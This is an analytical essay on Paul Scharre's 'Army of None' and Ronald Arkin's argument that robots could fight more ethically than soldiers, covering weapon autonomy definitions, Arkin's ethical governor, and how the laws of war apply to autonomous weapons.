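# Paul Scharre on the ethics of autonomous weapons and the debate with Ronald Arkin

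## The book, its author and the question it asks

In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre asks whether machines should decide whom to kill in war. The book is about autonomous weapons, which, once launched, search for, select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later wrote weapons policy at the Pentagon, approaches the question partly as a reporter. He watches drone swarms fight mock dogfights in California, interviews the officials who would have to approve such weapons, and talks to the campaigners who want to ban them before they spread.

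Two of Scharre's interviewees hold opposing views. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, thinks robots might one day fight more ethically than soldiers and so save civilians. Jody Williams, who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign against land mines, calls autonomous weapons morally reprehensible. Scharre's own position is somewhere between theirs, and he thinks a person should bear the moral burden of killing.

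### A soldier who wrote the policy

Scharre served four combat tours in Iraq and Afghanistan. He has worked on autonomy in weapons since 2008, at first as a civilian analyst in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. There he contributed to a 2011 planning document that kept the choice of individual targets under human control "for the foreseeable future", a phrase he admits meant little. He then led the working group that drafted Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the official American policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in November 2012.

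The directive regulates killer robots but does not ban them. Developers may use the normal purchasing rules for three kinds of system that were already in wide use: weapons whose targets a person chooses, defensive weapons that fire by themselves under supervision, and non-lethal systems such as radar jammers. Anything more novel needs approval from senior officials twice, once before formal development and again before the military fields it. The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree, and most of their criteria concern whether testing shows that the weapon behaves as its makers intended under realistic conditions. If it does, they may in principle approve it. Frank Kendall, the acquisition chief under President Obama, told Scharre that no weapon had yet come close to triggering the review.

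From 2014 Scharre ran the Ethical Autonomy Project at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He discloses his part in the directive, which is relevant because he helped create the policy under which the United States could one day approve the weapons that worry him.

### The girl with the goats

In the spring of 2004 Scharre's sniper team was watching infiltration routes on the Afghan side of the border with Pakistan. The men had hiked up a mountain all night and hidden behind an outcrop, but at daybreak it proved too low and a farmer saw their heads. Soon a girl of five or six came out of the village with two goats and walked a long, slow loop around them, often glancing over. The soldiers heard chirping and thought she was whistling to the goats. They later realised that the sound came from a radio and that she had been reporting their position to the Taliban.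 Taliban fighters arrived soon after she left, and after a firefight the team had to call for extraction.

Back at the safe house, the soldiers discussed what they would do differently next time. Nobody suggested shooting the girl, though on Scharre's reading of the laws of war (the treaties and customs that limit conduct in armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law) they could lawfully have done so. The law sets no minimum age for combatants. It goes by behaviour, and a person who spots for the enemy is taking part in the fighting. Scharre writes that killing her would still have been wrong. A machine with orders to kill lawful enemy combatants would have attacked her, which raises the question of whether a robot could distinguish what is lawful from what is right.

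The example is troubling because the robot in it identifies the girl correctly, applies the law correctly, and still kills her. Most worries about armed robots are about mistakes, such as taking a rake for a rifle or a bus for a troop carrier.

An engineer has an obvious reply, which is to add a rule against shooting children. Commanders already give soldiers rules of engagement tighter than the law requires, and a programmer could do the same. That would probably save this girl. It would do less for the next case, the one nobody thought of in advance, whereas the soldiers on the mountain needed no rule at all. (Scharre's legal claim also leans on an "if" that he spells out only in chapter 17: she was a lawful target if she was directly participating in hostilities. A lawyer might want to argue about that. It is hard to imagine anyone arguing about the moral half.)

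### Who chooses the target

Scharre uses "autonomy" to mean that a machine performs some task by itself, so it matters which task. Many weapons steer themselves, but far fewer choose their own targets. He therefore classifies weapons by what a person still does while the weapon searches for a target, decides to attack it and attacks.

In a semi-autonomous weapon, the machine automates some tasks but a person still chooses the target, an arrangement known as "human in the loop". One example is HARM, an American missile that homes in on enemy radars. It has a range of just over 90 kilometres and flies so fast that it stays in the air for only about four and a half minutes, so it is useless unless somebody has already found a particular radar to fire it at. Like an arrow, it can't be called back after launch, but a person has already chosen its target.

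A supervised autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets itself while a person watches and can stop it ("human on the loop"). Aegis, the combat system that defends US Navy ships, can work this way when missiles come in too fast for the crew to approve each shot. The crew sets beforehand which threats the system should engage and which to ignore. Because the sailors are on the same ship, they could in principle disable it by hand. At least thirty countries had defences of this kind when Scharre wrote, mostly for use against missiles, rockets and aircraft rather than people.

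With a fully autonomous weapon, nobody supervises the attack or can intervene ("human out of the loop"). Scharre's example is the Harpy, an Israeli drone that, like HARM, attacks enemy radars. The Harpy can stay in the air for more than two and a half hours and cover up to 500 kilometres, so the person launching it doesn't need to have a particular radar in mind. That person decides to destroy any enemy radars in the area, and the Harpy selects which one to attack.

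This scheme depends mainly on the comparison of the HARM missile with the Harpy. The Harpy has more room and time to search but need not be more intelligent, so Scharre concludes that freedom, rather than intelligence, makes a weapon autonomous. The same machine can also move from one class to another. His Roomba vacuum cleaner was supervised while he was at home to rescue it and fully autonomous when he went out. More often than he liked, he returned to find that it had cleaned only the bathroom.

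### Why people still dispute the definition

People who know the weapons well apply these categories differently. When Scharre gave his definition to Bob Work, then the deputy secretary of defense, Work replied that the United States had possessed a lethal autonomous weapon since 1945. He meant the Bat, a radar-guided bomb that airmen released against ships they already knew to be hostile. Scharre considers the Bat an ordinary homing weapon, and therefore semi-autonomous.

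Lockheed Martin had a different difficulty with LRASM, its long-range anti-ship missile. The company used the word "autonomous" three times in its online description until a *New York Times* article in November 2014 caused alarm. It then switched to "semi-autonomous" in several places, and later dropped that word too. Presumably the missile hadn't changed. Lockheed went on writing that LRASM would destroy a "predefined" target, and Scharre points out how much hangs on that word. If a sailor has picked out one ship, the missile is semi-autonomous. If the sailor has picked out only "enemy ships" and the missile hunts for them over a wide area, it is autonomous. (A simulation that Lockheed posted shows the sailor launching at a particular cruiser.)

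Scharre had complained about the confusion over definitions before he wrote the book. Campaigners wanted to ban "killer robots", he said in CNAS's *Before Anyone Bans Killer Robots, We Have to Define What They Are* (2015), but nobody was sure what those were. Eleven years later Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both used to work on the subject at the Pentagon, found much the same problem in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026). People use half a dozen terms interchangeably, while one speaker means a cruise missile that can fly without GPS and another means the Terminator. In their view, everyone wants a yes-or-no answer to a question of degree, namely how much discretion the weapon has in selecting and engaging targets. Horowitz and Kahn would also distinguish weapons from the software that recommends targets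 to commanders, because people using that software still decide whether to go ahead.

The confusion contributed to the Pentagon's public rupture with the AI company Anthropic in 2026, Horowitz and Kahn write, because the company's chief executive meant something different by "fully autonomous weapons" from what the Pentagon means by "autonomous weapon systems". In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz said he had no quarrel with the company's position, but that nobody knows what its phrase means. A group of government experts that meets in Geneva under a UN weapons convention adopted a report on 4 September 2026, but its members could agree only on a characterisation of such weapons, which falls short of a definition. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of a journal of international law, is subtitled "Consensus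 Without Agreement?"

The Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09 in January 2023 and kept its basic position that a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The semi-autonomous category is harder to define because it allows an operator to choose a "discrete group of potential targets" instead of a single one. In July 2026, Tan argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the boundary between the two classes was still unclear and that the definitions should be updated. Work, for example, described to Scharre a future missile that flies 150 nautical miles to an area where sensors have found a Russian battalion group, then chooses for itself among the tanks, artillery and infantry vehicles. It is unclear whether the battalion counts as one target chosen by a person or as many targets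 chosen by the missile.

Horowitz was a frequent co-author of Scharre's and co-directed the project at CNAS, so the two men's insistence on settling definitions first comes from a fairly small group of colleagues. It can also suit a government in no hurry to sign a treaty. Their position is still reasonable, because anyone who thinks it wrong for a machine to decide to kill should be able to say whether the Harpy already does so when it attacks a radar, which usually has a crew.

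### The legal rules and the two kinds of moral argument

Three rules from the laws of war come up throughout the debate. Distinction requires fighters to tell military targets from civilians and forbids deliberate attacks on civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. The third rule forbids attacking anyone who is *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight through capture, surrender, wounds or sickness. If Scharre is right about the girl on the mountain, distinction did not protect her, because she had lost a civilian's immunity by spotting for the Taliban.

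Moral arguments about autonomous weapons can be consequentialist or deontological. Consequentialists judge an act by its results, such as the number of civilians killed, while deontologists hold that some acts are wrong whatever their results. Peter Asaro, a philosopher at The New School who in 2009 co-founded a group calling for a ban on such weapons, gave Scharre the familiar example of a terrorist who knows where a ticking bomb is and would reveal its location under torture. A consequentialist may well approve of torturing him to save lives, but someone who thinks torture is evil in itself will refuse, however many people are in danger. Asaro puts letting a machine kill people in the same class as torture.

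Both sides include consequentialists. Many campaigners want a ban because they predict that autonomous weapons would kill large numbers of civilians. Some of their opponents expect the weapons to become more precise than soldiers, and say armies would then have a duty to use them. Good enough casualty figures could in principle refute either argument, but not Asaro's, because he objects to machines killing people however good their record is.

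### Lawful, right and wise

Much of this was hypothetical in 2018, though Scharre could point to the Harpy and to TASM, an anti-ship missile that the US Navy kept in service from 1982 to 1994 but never fired in combat. TASM could search for Soviet ships by itself but could not reliably tell them from merchant vessels, and a retired officer who had trained on it remembered "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". In his chapter on law, however, Scharre states flatly that fully autonomous weapons do not yet exist. That contradicts his account of the Harpy, unless he means only weapons that hunt people, the kind campaigners fear most. Since then, autonomous drones have killed soldiers near Bakhmut and three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, as Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) reports in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*.

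Scharre asks whether it is lawful, right and wise to let a weapon choose its targets, and gives each question a chapter. The girl with the goats shows that an act can be lawful but wrong. He uses the hand grenade to show that wisdom is a separate question from both. Most grenades have a fuse of three to five seconds, though no treaty requires this. With a shorter fuse the grenade would go off just after it left the thrower's hand, and with a longer one the enemy could throw it back. Autonomous weapons might likewise be lawful and ethical but still endanger everyone if they started or widened a war that no leader had chosen.

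On his first page, Scharre describes the night of 26 September 1983, when a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, watched a new warning system report that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. Petrov thought the odds that the attack was real were about even, and he told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. He was right. Sunlight on the tops of clouds had caused the satellites to give a false alarm. Scharre writes that a machine in Petrov's place would have done whatever it was programmed to do.

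## Ronald Arkin's case that robots could fight more ethically than soldiers

Ronald Arkin had been building robots for nearly twenty years when, in the early 2000s, he asked himself what would follow if robotics actually worked. He directed Georgia Tech's Mobile Robot Laboratory until 2022, according to IEEE's profile *Ronald Arkin*, and the US Army helped pay for his research on armed robots. He thinks real soldiers behave badly enough that a machine could do better, whereas people who object to armed robots often compare them with a conscientious soldier.

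### The argument in steps

Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), argues roughly as follows:

1. Soldiers commit war crimes, and training has not stopped them.
2. Fear, anger, revenge and the need to protect oneself are among the causes.
3. Engineers can build robots without these emotions, and a robot can hold its fire even if doing so gets it destroyed.
4. Robots could therefore come to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though not perfectly.
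5. If they did, they would save civilians, and armies ought to use them.

Arkin put the conclusion more strongly in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), writing that there may even be a moral imperative to use such robots.

It matters a great deal that robots can be sacrificed. A soldier at a roadblock who waits to see what a driver is reaching for may be killed. A robot can wait, and if it misjudges the driver, the army loses a machine. Arkin also expects that robots could carry sensors that see through walls, combine reports from many sources faster than a person can, and watch the soldiers beside them and report crimes. They could also avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin thinks this tendency contributed to the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner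 in 1988.

The claim about causes is weaker than it seems, because Arkin's own list of explanations for war crimes includes unclear orders, weak leadership and pressure to produce a high body count, as well as revenge, frustration and pleasure in killing. A robot wouldn't be angry about a dead friend, but it would still get unclear orders, and whoever set its targets would still feel that pressure.

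### What the Army surveys found

Arkin's main evidence about present-day soldiers is a 2006 report from the Army Surgeon General's office on the mental health and ethics of American troops in Iraq. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Well over a third thought torture should be allowed to save a comrade or obtain important information, and 17 percent thought all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60 percent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

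About 10 percent admitted mistreating noncombatants themselves. Scharre, using both the 2006 and 2007 surveys, puts the figure at around 5 percent. The two figures are probably compatible, because Arkin's includes people who had needlessly damaged property, while Scharre's covers only those who had hit or kicked someone. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating noncombatants as those with low levels, which is the finding that helps Arkin's case most.

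Scharre warns that these answers are not evidence of actual war crimes. Soldiers who approve of torture on a questionnaire may never torture anyone, and those who have may not admit it to the Army. The link with anger doesn't show that anger caused the mistreatment, since heavy combat could produce both. Arkin also quotes the percentages without saying how many people answered. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, a later article on Arkin's side, cites a "staggering" number of admitted war crimes in the same survey, which overstates what the figures show. The figures suggest that the human standard is low, but they don't show whether a robot would meet it.

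The Army could have learned more by repeating the questions about ethical behaviour, but it dropped them after 2007. Scharre suspects a lack of interest at best and wilful blindness at worst.

### How the ethical governor works

In 2008 Arkin wrote a technical report for the Army Research Office on whether an autonomous weapon could in principle comply with the laws of war. He concluded that it could, and he and his colleagues built a prototype of the "ethical governor", the software that would make it comply. The governor sits between the robot's controller, which proposes an action, and the machinery that carries it out. It is named after the device that kept steam engines running within safe limits.

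The team wrote each rule as a short record of whether it is a prohibition or an obligation, where it comes from, whether it is active on the current mission, and when it applies, with the conditions written as a logical formula. The rule protecting cultural property, for example, applies when the robot has identified its target and the target is near a cultural landmark. Prohibitions from the laws of war stay in long-term memory, and changing them requires "two-key" permission. Rules of engagement for the particular mission go into short-term memory. They can include prohibitions too, and they are the source of the obligations, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged".

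The robot may fire only if all of these conditions hold:

- Commanders have authorised lethal force, there is a military need for it, and a person has accepted responsibility.
- The sensors have identified the target with a certainty above a threshold set before the mission.
- No active prohibition applies.
- At least one active obligation applies.
- The expected harm to civilians is acceptable given the target's importance.

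*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype of a separate component for responsibility, which advises the operator before the mission. Arkin's governor is stricter than the law, which permits a soldier to shoot any lawful target. The governor also requires an obligation, meaning the robot must have been told to attack targets of that kind.

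The governor starts with the most effective weapon and considers every position from which the robot could release it. It discards positions that would break a prohibition, such as one that would damage a hospital, and calculates the expected civilian deaths and damage for the rest. If even the best position would do too much harm, it tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon is acceptable, it blocks the attack. The team graded military necessity from 1 to 5. The governor allows no collateral damage at level 1, a low amount at level 2, a medium amount at levels 3 and 4, and a high amount at level 5. These values and the weapon statistics were hypothetical. In the statistics, a 500-pound bomb had a 90 percent chance of destroying a small convoy and endangered civilians within 2,000 feet, while a Hellfire missile had a 20 percent chance and endangered civilians within 20 feet.

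The team then tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a zone where it was allowed to attack. Its controller proposed an attack to kill them, but the governor blocked it because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings, though the bomb might kill the people in the taxi.

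These tests showed that the rules worked as written once targets were correctly identified. The simulation supplied the identifications, and the team acknowledged that reliable identification was a major assumption. *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Arkin, 2014) lists a 2006 news story about the American military declining to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral, so the governor's decision in the funeral scenario was one that people had already made without it. A recording from an Apache helicopter, also in his slides, supports his case better. Someone, probably the pilot, reports that a man is wounded, and a commander answers without hesitating, "Hit him." The governor's instructions for a target known to be wounded are to hold fire and notify friendly forces to take a prisoner.

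The girl with the goats is a harder case. The governor might well have spared her. A robot that mistook her radio for whistling, as the soldiers did, would have held its fire, and so would one without orders to attack enemy scouts. But if the sensors correctly identified her as a Taliban scout and the mission required attacking scouts, the governor would let the robot shoot. On Scharre's reading of the law, she would count as a combatant and no prohibition would apply, and there were no civilians nearby to include in the harm estimate. Better sensors would therefore make her death more likely, which is an uncomfortable result for the design because its sensors are supposed to be its weak point.

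### The precedent of precision-guided bombs

Scharre finds some support for Arkin in the history of precision-guided weapons, which he thinks have arguably saved more lives in war than any treaty banning a weapon. In the Second World War, a typical bomb had an even chance of landing inside a circle 1.25 miles across. An air force needed more than 9,000 bombs and 3,000 flights to have a 90 percent chance of destroying an average-sized target. Some guided weapons now land within five feet of the aim point, and one aircraft can destroy several targets in a single flight. Air forces wanted this accuracy to win battles, and the reduction in civilian deaths was a side effect.

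As bombs became more precise, people came to expect fewer civilian deaths. Historians estimate that American bombing of Japanese cities in World War II killed over 300,000 civilians, more than 100,000 of them in one night in Tokyo. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted between three and sixteen civilian deaths from American drone strikes in Somalia, Pakistan and Yemen in 2015, and even those were controversial. Arkin calls autonomous weapons "next-generation precision-guided munitions". He points out that Human Rights Watch treated the use of precision weapons in cities as a moral imperative. He therefore finds it contradictory for the organisation to demand a ban on robots before anyone has researched whether they would protect civilians better.

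The casualty comparison exaggerates what accuracy alone achieved, because American commanders burned Japanese cities on purpose and a few drone strikes are a much smaller undertaking than a world war. Dawes (2022), in *Autonomous weapons as a solution to war crimes?*, a paper for the campaign group Article 36, adds that official reports probably undercount civilians killed by drones, and cites a former UN investigator who called the "surgical precision" of drones a myth. A guidance system also only helps a bomb hit a target that somebody chose, so it is a good precedent for adding automation to weapons but a weaker one for letting them choose targets.

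### A moratorium, an adviser and a narrow set of uses

Arkin's policy is more cautious than his argument might suggest. He told Scharre that he supports a moratorium on developing autonomous weapons until people better understand what they would gain and lose. He opposes a ban, which he compared to Luddism, because it would rule out ever finding a good use for the technology and might stop the research needed to find one. The only ban he "could possibly support" would cover weapons that learn in the field, unsupervised, to attack new kinds of target. (In 2013 he had written that he was "not averse" to an outright ban, in an essay that mostly argues against one.)

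In his 2014 slides, Arkin confines the robots to specialised missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a demilitarised zone. He wants them to fight alongside soldiers, in wars between states and not in counterinsurgency. These limits make the engineering more plausible, but they would mostly keep the robots out of the kind of war in which he documents soldiers behaving badly. The surveys describe troops fighting insurgents in Iraq, and the girl on the mountain was helping insurgents in Afghanistan.

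Arkin also has a proposal that needs no autonomous weapon, a "software safety" on a soldier's rifle that would assess the situation and warn the soldier against an unlawful shot. He had heard, third-hand, of a marine who was about to commit an atrocity but stopped when his lieutenant said "Marines don't do that". Software might have the same effect, though Arkin admits that a moment of doubt could also get a soldier killed. He wants the governor in the weapon itself, at the point of killing, not "back in some general's office".

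A weapon that can judge when to withhold fire has most of the abilities it needs to fire by itself, and this worries the campaigners. Jody Williams told Scharre she had no doubt that armies would use such weapons, whatever they now say about keeping people in control. When Scharre asked Arkin whether militaries would refrain from using them, Arkin wasn't sure.

Arkin has not become much more optimistic about the timetable. In the conclusion of his original report, reproduced in the blog post *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, he wrote that it was too early to tell whether the project would succeed. He repeated the sentence in 2010 and added telling combatants from noncombatants to the list of unsolved problems. In a 2017 chapter for UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, he still described the field as very early basic research and put its possible use in battle "a decade or two away".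 Autonomous drones have since killed people in Ukraine, so autonomous weapons came into use before he expected the technology for making them ethical to be ready. His list of publications, *Ronald Craig Arkin*, includes a 2019 proposal for regulation written with Scharre and five others.

### Mercy and cold killing

Emotions also stop soldiers from killing. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the philosopher Michael Walzer collected cases of what he called the "naked soldier", in which a scout or sniper can't bring himself to shoot an enemy he sees bathing, smoking or watching the sunrise. The laws of war allow the shot, and a robot following its programming would take it, killing some men whom a person would have spared.

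Scharre raised this with an Army colonel at West Point. The colonel's soldiers had come across a group of insurgents in Baghdad who were outnumbered and had no cover. The insurgents threw down their weapons and fled, and the Americans let them go. The colonel was furious, because the men had not surrendered and would return to fight. He said an autonomous weapon would have fired, and he considered that a point in its favor. One of Walzer's snipers saw both sides of the problem when he couldn't shoot a bathing man and passed his rifle to a comrade who could.

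The colonel accepts in reply that robots would be merciless and defends them for it. Arkin's defence differs slightly because it concerns civilians. He could say that sparing an enemy soldier is admirable but that protecting noncombatants comes first. In his 2010 paper, however, he shows little sense that losing such mercy would matter. He includes, under the heading "Human Failings in the Battlefield", S. L. A. Marshall's much-disputed claim that only 15 percent of the men Marshall interviewed in the Second World War had fired at enemy positions. A reader of Walzer might count that reluctance in the soldiers' favour.

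Scharre thinks this kind of mercy is too rare to have much effect on the number of lives lost. But personal atrocities may also account for only a small share of deaths. Dawes argues that most harm to civilians comes from mistakes, accumulated collateral damage and practices that armies have learned to treat as normal. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, cite research attributing nearly half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. If that is typical, Arkin's robots would be most likely to save civilians through better sensors and more patience, and their lack of anger would matter less than he suggests.

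Renic and Schwarz's more serious objection is that Arkin worries about the wrong kind of crime. Rage has produced many atrocities, but some of the worst killing in history was calm and organised. In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by body count, and troops came to see anyone in loose black clothing as a potential enemy. Renic and Schwarz draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman to describe how people lose their inhibitions about killing when an authority approves it, when routine leaves few occasions to think about it, and when the victims become items in a category. They expect autonomous weapons to encourage all of this, because operators would defer to the machine and software would reduce each target to a pattern in data.

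The governor would offer little protection against a policy like the one in Vietnam. It applies its rules to people the rest of the system has already classified, so if commanders label every man in black clothing a combatant, it will treat him as one. But Renic and Schwarz's examples also show how little human involvement helped, since soldiers did the shooting in Vietnam. The history counts against robots in particular only if enough soldiers refused to fire, or deliberately aimed high, to make a difference, and nobody knows how many did.

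The argument has continued. The law scholar Kevin Jon Heller holds that autonomous weapons don't decide anything and only carry out targeting rules that people wrote. Schwarz and Renic (2025) replied to him in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, part of a symposium on his article.

### Automation without removing the person

Scharre accepts much of what Arkin says about machines but doesn't think it justifies autonomous weapons. A robot at the roadblock can wait before shooting because no soldier is inside it, and that is still true if a soldier several miles away watches through its camera and decides whether to shoot. Better sensors and software that recognises a hospital would help the distant soldier too. In Scharre's view, people who call fully autonomous weapons more humane have confused the large benefits of adding automation with the effects of removing the human decision.

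This objection applies even to the governor. It can only block or limit an attack that something else has proposed, and it could do so just as well if a person proposed the attack. A weapon that fired only when a soldier chose the target and the governor found no violation would have stopped the Apache crew from shooting the wounded man, provided the system could recognise what the pilot had already reported. It would also let a soldier spare the girl. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* argues that an autonomous drone on Arkin's model would never have attacked the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, which American forces bombed in 2015, because its rules would have included the coordinates of protected buildings. A human-operated drone with the same software could also have blocked the attack if somebody had loaded the right coordinates.

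Arkin has two replies. First, people can still use bad judgement from a distance, and he cites abuses of Predator and Reaper drones under direct human control. Second, and more importantly, a remote operator needs time and a working radio link. Arkin expects battles to become too fast for people to direct, and if an enemy jams the link, the robot is either useless or has to act on its own. These are good military reasons for autonomy, but they are ethical reasons only where waiting for a person would lead to more innocent deaths than it prevented. Scharre allows that there may be such cases, for example rescuing hostages where communications are cut off, or destroying mobile launchers armed with weapons of mass destruction before they can fire.

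## Whether autonomous weapons can obey the laws of war, and who answers for their errors

Scharre found nothing in the laws of war that forbids a machine from selecting a target. Distinction, proportionality and the other rules concern what an attack does to people and don't specify who or what picks each target. The rules also bind people, not equipment, and the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, which he quotes, states that an inanimate object couldn't have an obligation. A person may therefore let a weapon choose targets, as long as a person has first judged the attack lawful.

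Steve Goose, who ran the arms division of Human Rights Watch when Scharre interviewed him, expected that in practice autonomous weapons would be unable to tell civilians from combatants or notice that someone was surrendering, with "lots of civilians dying" as a result. He granted that a state might find isolated circumstances in which it could use such weapons lawfully, but he doubted that it would stop there. He cited land mines as a precedent. A UN protocol required armies to mark their minefields and keep mines away from populated areas, and most of the harm might have been avoided if armies had obeyed it. They didn't, and many states then banned anti-personnel mines altogether.

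Scharre and Goose can both be right, because Scharre asks whether lawful use is possible and Goose asks whether it is likely. The gap between possible and likely depends on which law of war is at issue, and even more on what the weapon targets and where.

### Distinction

A submarine is hard to find but easy to classify. A large metal object under the sea is very probably a military submarine, and there are no civilians around it. The navy's main worry is that the submarine might be its own. An armed man in the Afghan mountains is easy to see but hard to classify. Scharre often met men there who carried guns but were farmers or woodcutters protecting themselves. He had to judge from their behavior whether they were hostile, and often even that wasn't enough to tell. Tanks and radars fall between the two, because armies use camouflage and decoys and cities are full of stray signals. Trucks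 are harder, since civilians drive them too.

Scharre's best example is a firefight in Iraq's Diyala province during the American "surge" of 2007–2008. He had gone with Iraqi troops and their American advisers to a market where Iraqi police and al-Qaeda were reportedly fighting. The shooting stopped as they arrived. Then gunfire from a rooftop hit an Iraqi soldier and killed a wounded civilian the soldiers were dragging to safety, and more bullets came from down the street. American Apache helicopter crews were about to attack the rooftops but called it off because the people there looked like friendly forces from the air. The people down the street were probably Iraqi police, some of them auxiliaries in civilian clothes. Afterwards, men with AK-47s ran away, and nobody could say whether they were policemen, insurgents or both.

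A weapon with the rule "shoot back if fired upon" would have killed allies that day. Scharre concluded that telling friend from enemy in such a fight would take human-level intelligence, at least about war, and that no such technology was on the horizon. That forecast has aged badly for AI in general. His standard for weapons is also higher than the one the soldiers met, because nobody in the market could read anyone's intentions. Soldiers can also err in the other direction, by shooting the wrong people, as the title of an essay by another former Ranger suggests. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) starts from a twenty-seven-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009 and still argues for human judgement.

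An Apache crew prevented more deaths in Diyala by holding its fire when it had doubts. Engineers could build a machine to do the same, and Arkin wants them to. But Scharre says that in a year in Iraq he was never certain that the person in his sights was an insurgent. A weapon that required certainty would not have fired all year. Civilians would have been safe from it, but an army would soon lower the threshold, and their safety would then depend on how far.

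### Proportionality

Proportionality is harder to automate, even for a weapon that attacks only tanks, because there is no accepted formula for deciding particular cases, as the legal scholars Kenneth Anderson, Daniel Reisner and Matthew Waxman point out. Scharre describes three ways to use an autonomous weapon while complying with the rule.

The most ambitious approach is to let the machine judge whether an attack is proportionate. It would have to find the people near the target, work out which of them are civilians, predict how many the attack would kill, and decide whether the target is worth those deaths. Scharre thought in 2018 that this last step needed moral reasoning beyond the AI of the time.

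Alternatively, a person sets a limit in advance on civilian deaths for each type of target, and the weapon counts the civilians present and calls off the attack if there are too many. Arkin's ethical governor is a more elaborate version of this. The weapon doesn't have to make the moral judgement, but it still has to count civilians correctly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a commander will accept up to three civilian deaths to destroy a missile launcher. The weapon finds a launcher with nine people around it and classes seven as crew and two as civilians. Two is within the limit, so it attacks and kills everyone. But four of the seven were villagers whom the crew had forced to dig the vehicle out of the mud. The attack has killed six civilians, twice what the commander would accept, although the weapon applied the limit correctly to its own count.

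Villagers digging out a launcher look a lot like its crew, so a sharper camera wouldn't have helped much. The limit can also go out of date. If the launcher has already fired its only missile, destroying it is worth less, and even three deaths may be too many.

The remaining method does not require the weapon to sense civilians. A person decides before launch that the target is so important, or the warhead so small, that the attack will be proportionate whoever is nearby. Scharre's examples are mobile launchers with nuclear missiles, and small charges that can wreck a vehicle without hurting people next to it. He expects such cases to be unusual in populated areas. This method also leaves the least judgment to the machine, which fits his general reading of the law.

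A related rule obliges commanders to take "all feasible precautions" to protect civilians. It might require a person to supervise an autonomous weapon whenever that is feasible. But if autonomous weapons became more precise and reliable than people, the rule might require commanders to use them.

### Surrender and wounds

The rule protecting anyone *hors de combat* may be the hardest for a weapon that targets people to follow, because it applies even where there are no civilians. It hardly matters for a weapon that attacks radars in an empty desert. Scharre imagines small robots sent into an enemy tunnel complex to kill the soldiers inside. Their makers could avoid the problem of distinction by assuming that everyone there was a combatant. They would still need to know what the robots would do when somebody put his hands up. An army doesn't have to offer its enemies a chance to surrender,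 but it may not ignore a surrender.

Software in 2018 could already recognise a white flag or raised arms. Rob Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, objects that "recognizing surrender is fundamentally a question of recognizing an intention". Soldiers might raise their arms to stop the weapon and then go on fighting, which is illegal but would work very well against a machine that treated every such gesture as surrender. If its makers respond by making it less ready to accept these gestures, it will kill people who really have given up. Wounds cause the same difficulty, because an injured man who is out of the fight may still be moving, and an unhurt man may be lying still and waiting to fight.

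John Canning, a retired weapons designer for the US Navy, proposed getting round this by having autonomous weapons attack other weapons. A machine would look for the outline of an AK-47 and try to destroy the rifle without killing the man holding it, "targeting either the bow or the arrow but not the human archer". Scharre calls the solution elegant and thinks it would avoid some of the worst problems, since surrendering soldiers and civilians could protect themselves by moving away from military equipment. He admits that shooting a rifle out of someone's hands is probably impractical, and adds that the law doesn't demand it.

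That admission seriously weakens the proposal. Without the precision, a weapon that aims at rifles kills the people holding them, including Scharre's Afghan woodcutters. "Let the machines target machines" works much better for tanks and radars, and it describes what a Harpy already does. Opponents of autonomous weapons make a similar distinction between people and objects. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on its blog on 3 December, calls for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

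### How much one approval can cover

If a person has to approve the attack but not every target, how much the weapon can do on its own depends on what counts as one attack. The Geneva Conventions define attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Scharre reads the plural "acts" as a sign that a single attack may include many engagements, so a person could approve the attack once and let the weapon carry out the engagements.

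The approval can't cover a whole war, however. Anderson told Scharre that an attack is smaller than a campaign, and a 1987 Red Cross commentary describes it as an operation "limited in time and place". The limit is also practical, because the person who approves an attack is judging particular facts, such as which enemy units are in the valley, whether the villagers have left, and how the weapon behaves in that terrain. The longer the weapon searches and the further it goes, the less reliable those facts become, until it is carrying out an attack that nobody would still approve. Land mines are the extreme case. A soldier may have buried one lawfully in front of an advancing army, and it can still kill a farmer years after the war ends.

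By this test, a search as long as the Harpy's might be acceptable over open sea but reckless over a city at the start of the school day. The law sets no specific limit in hours or kilometres. Scharre concedes that this leaves considerable flexibility and that campaigners may find his answer unsatisfying. They have some reason to, because a government could stretch the meaning of "attack" if it wanted to.

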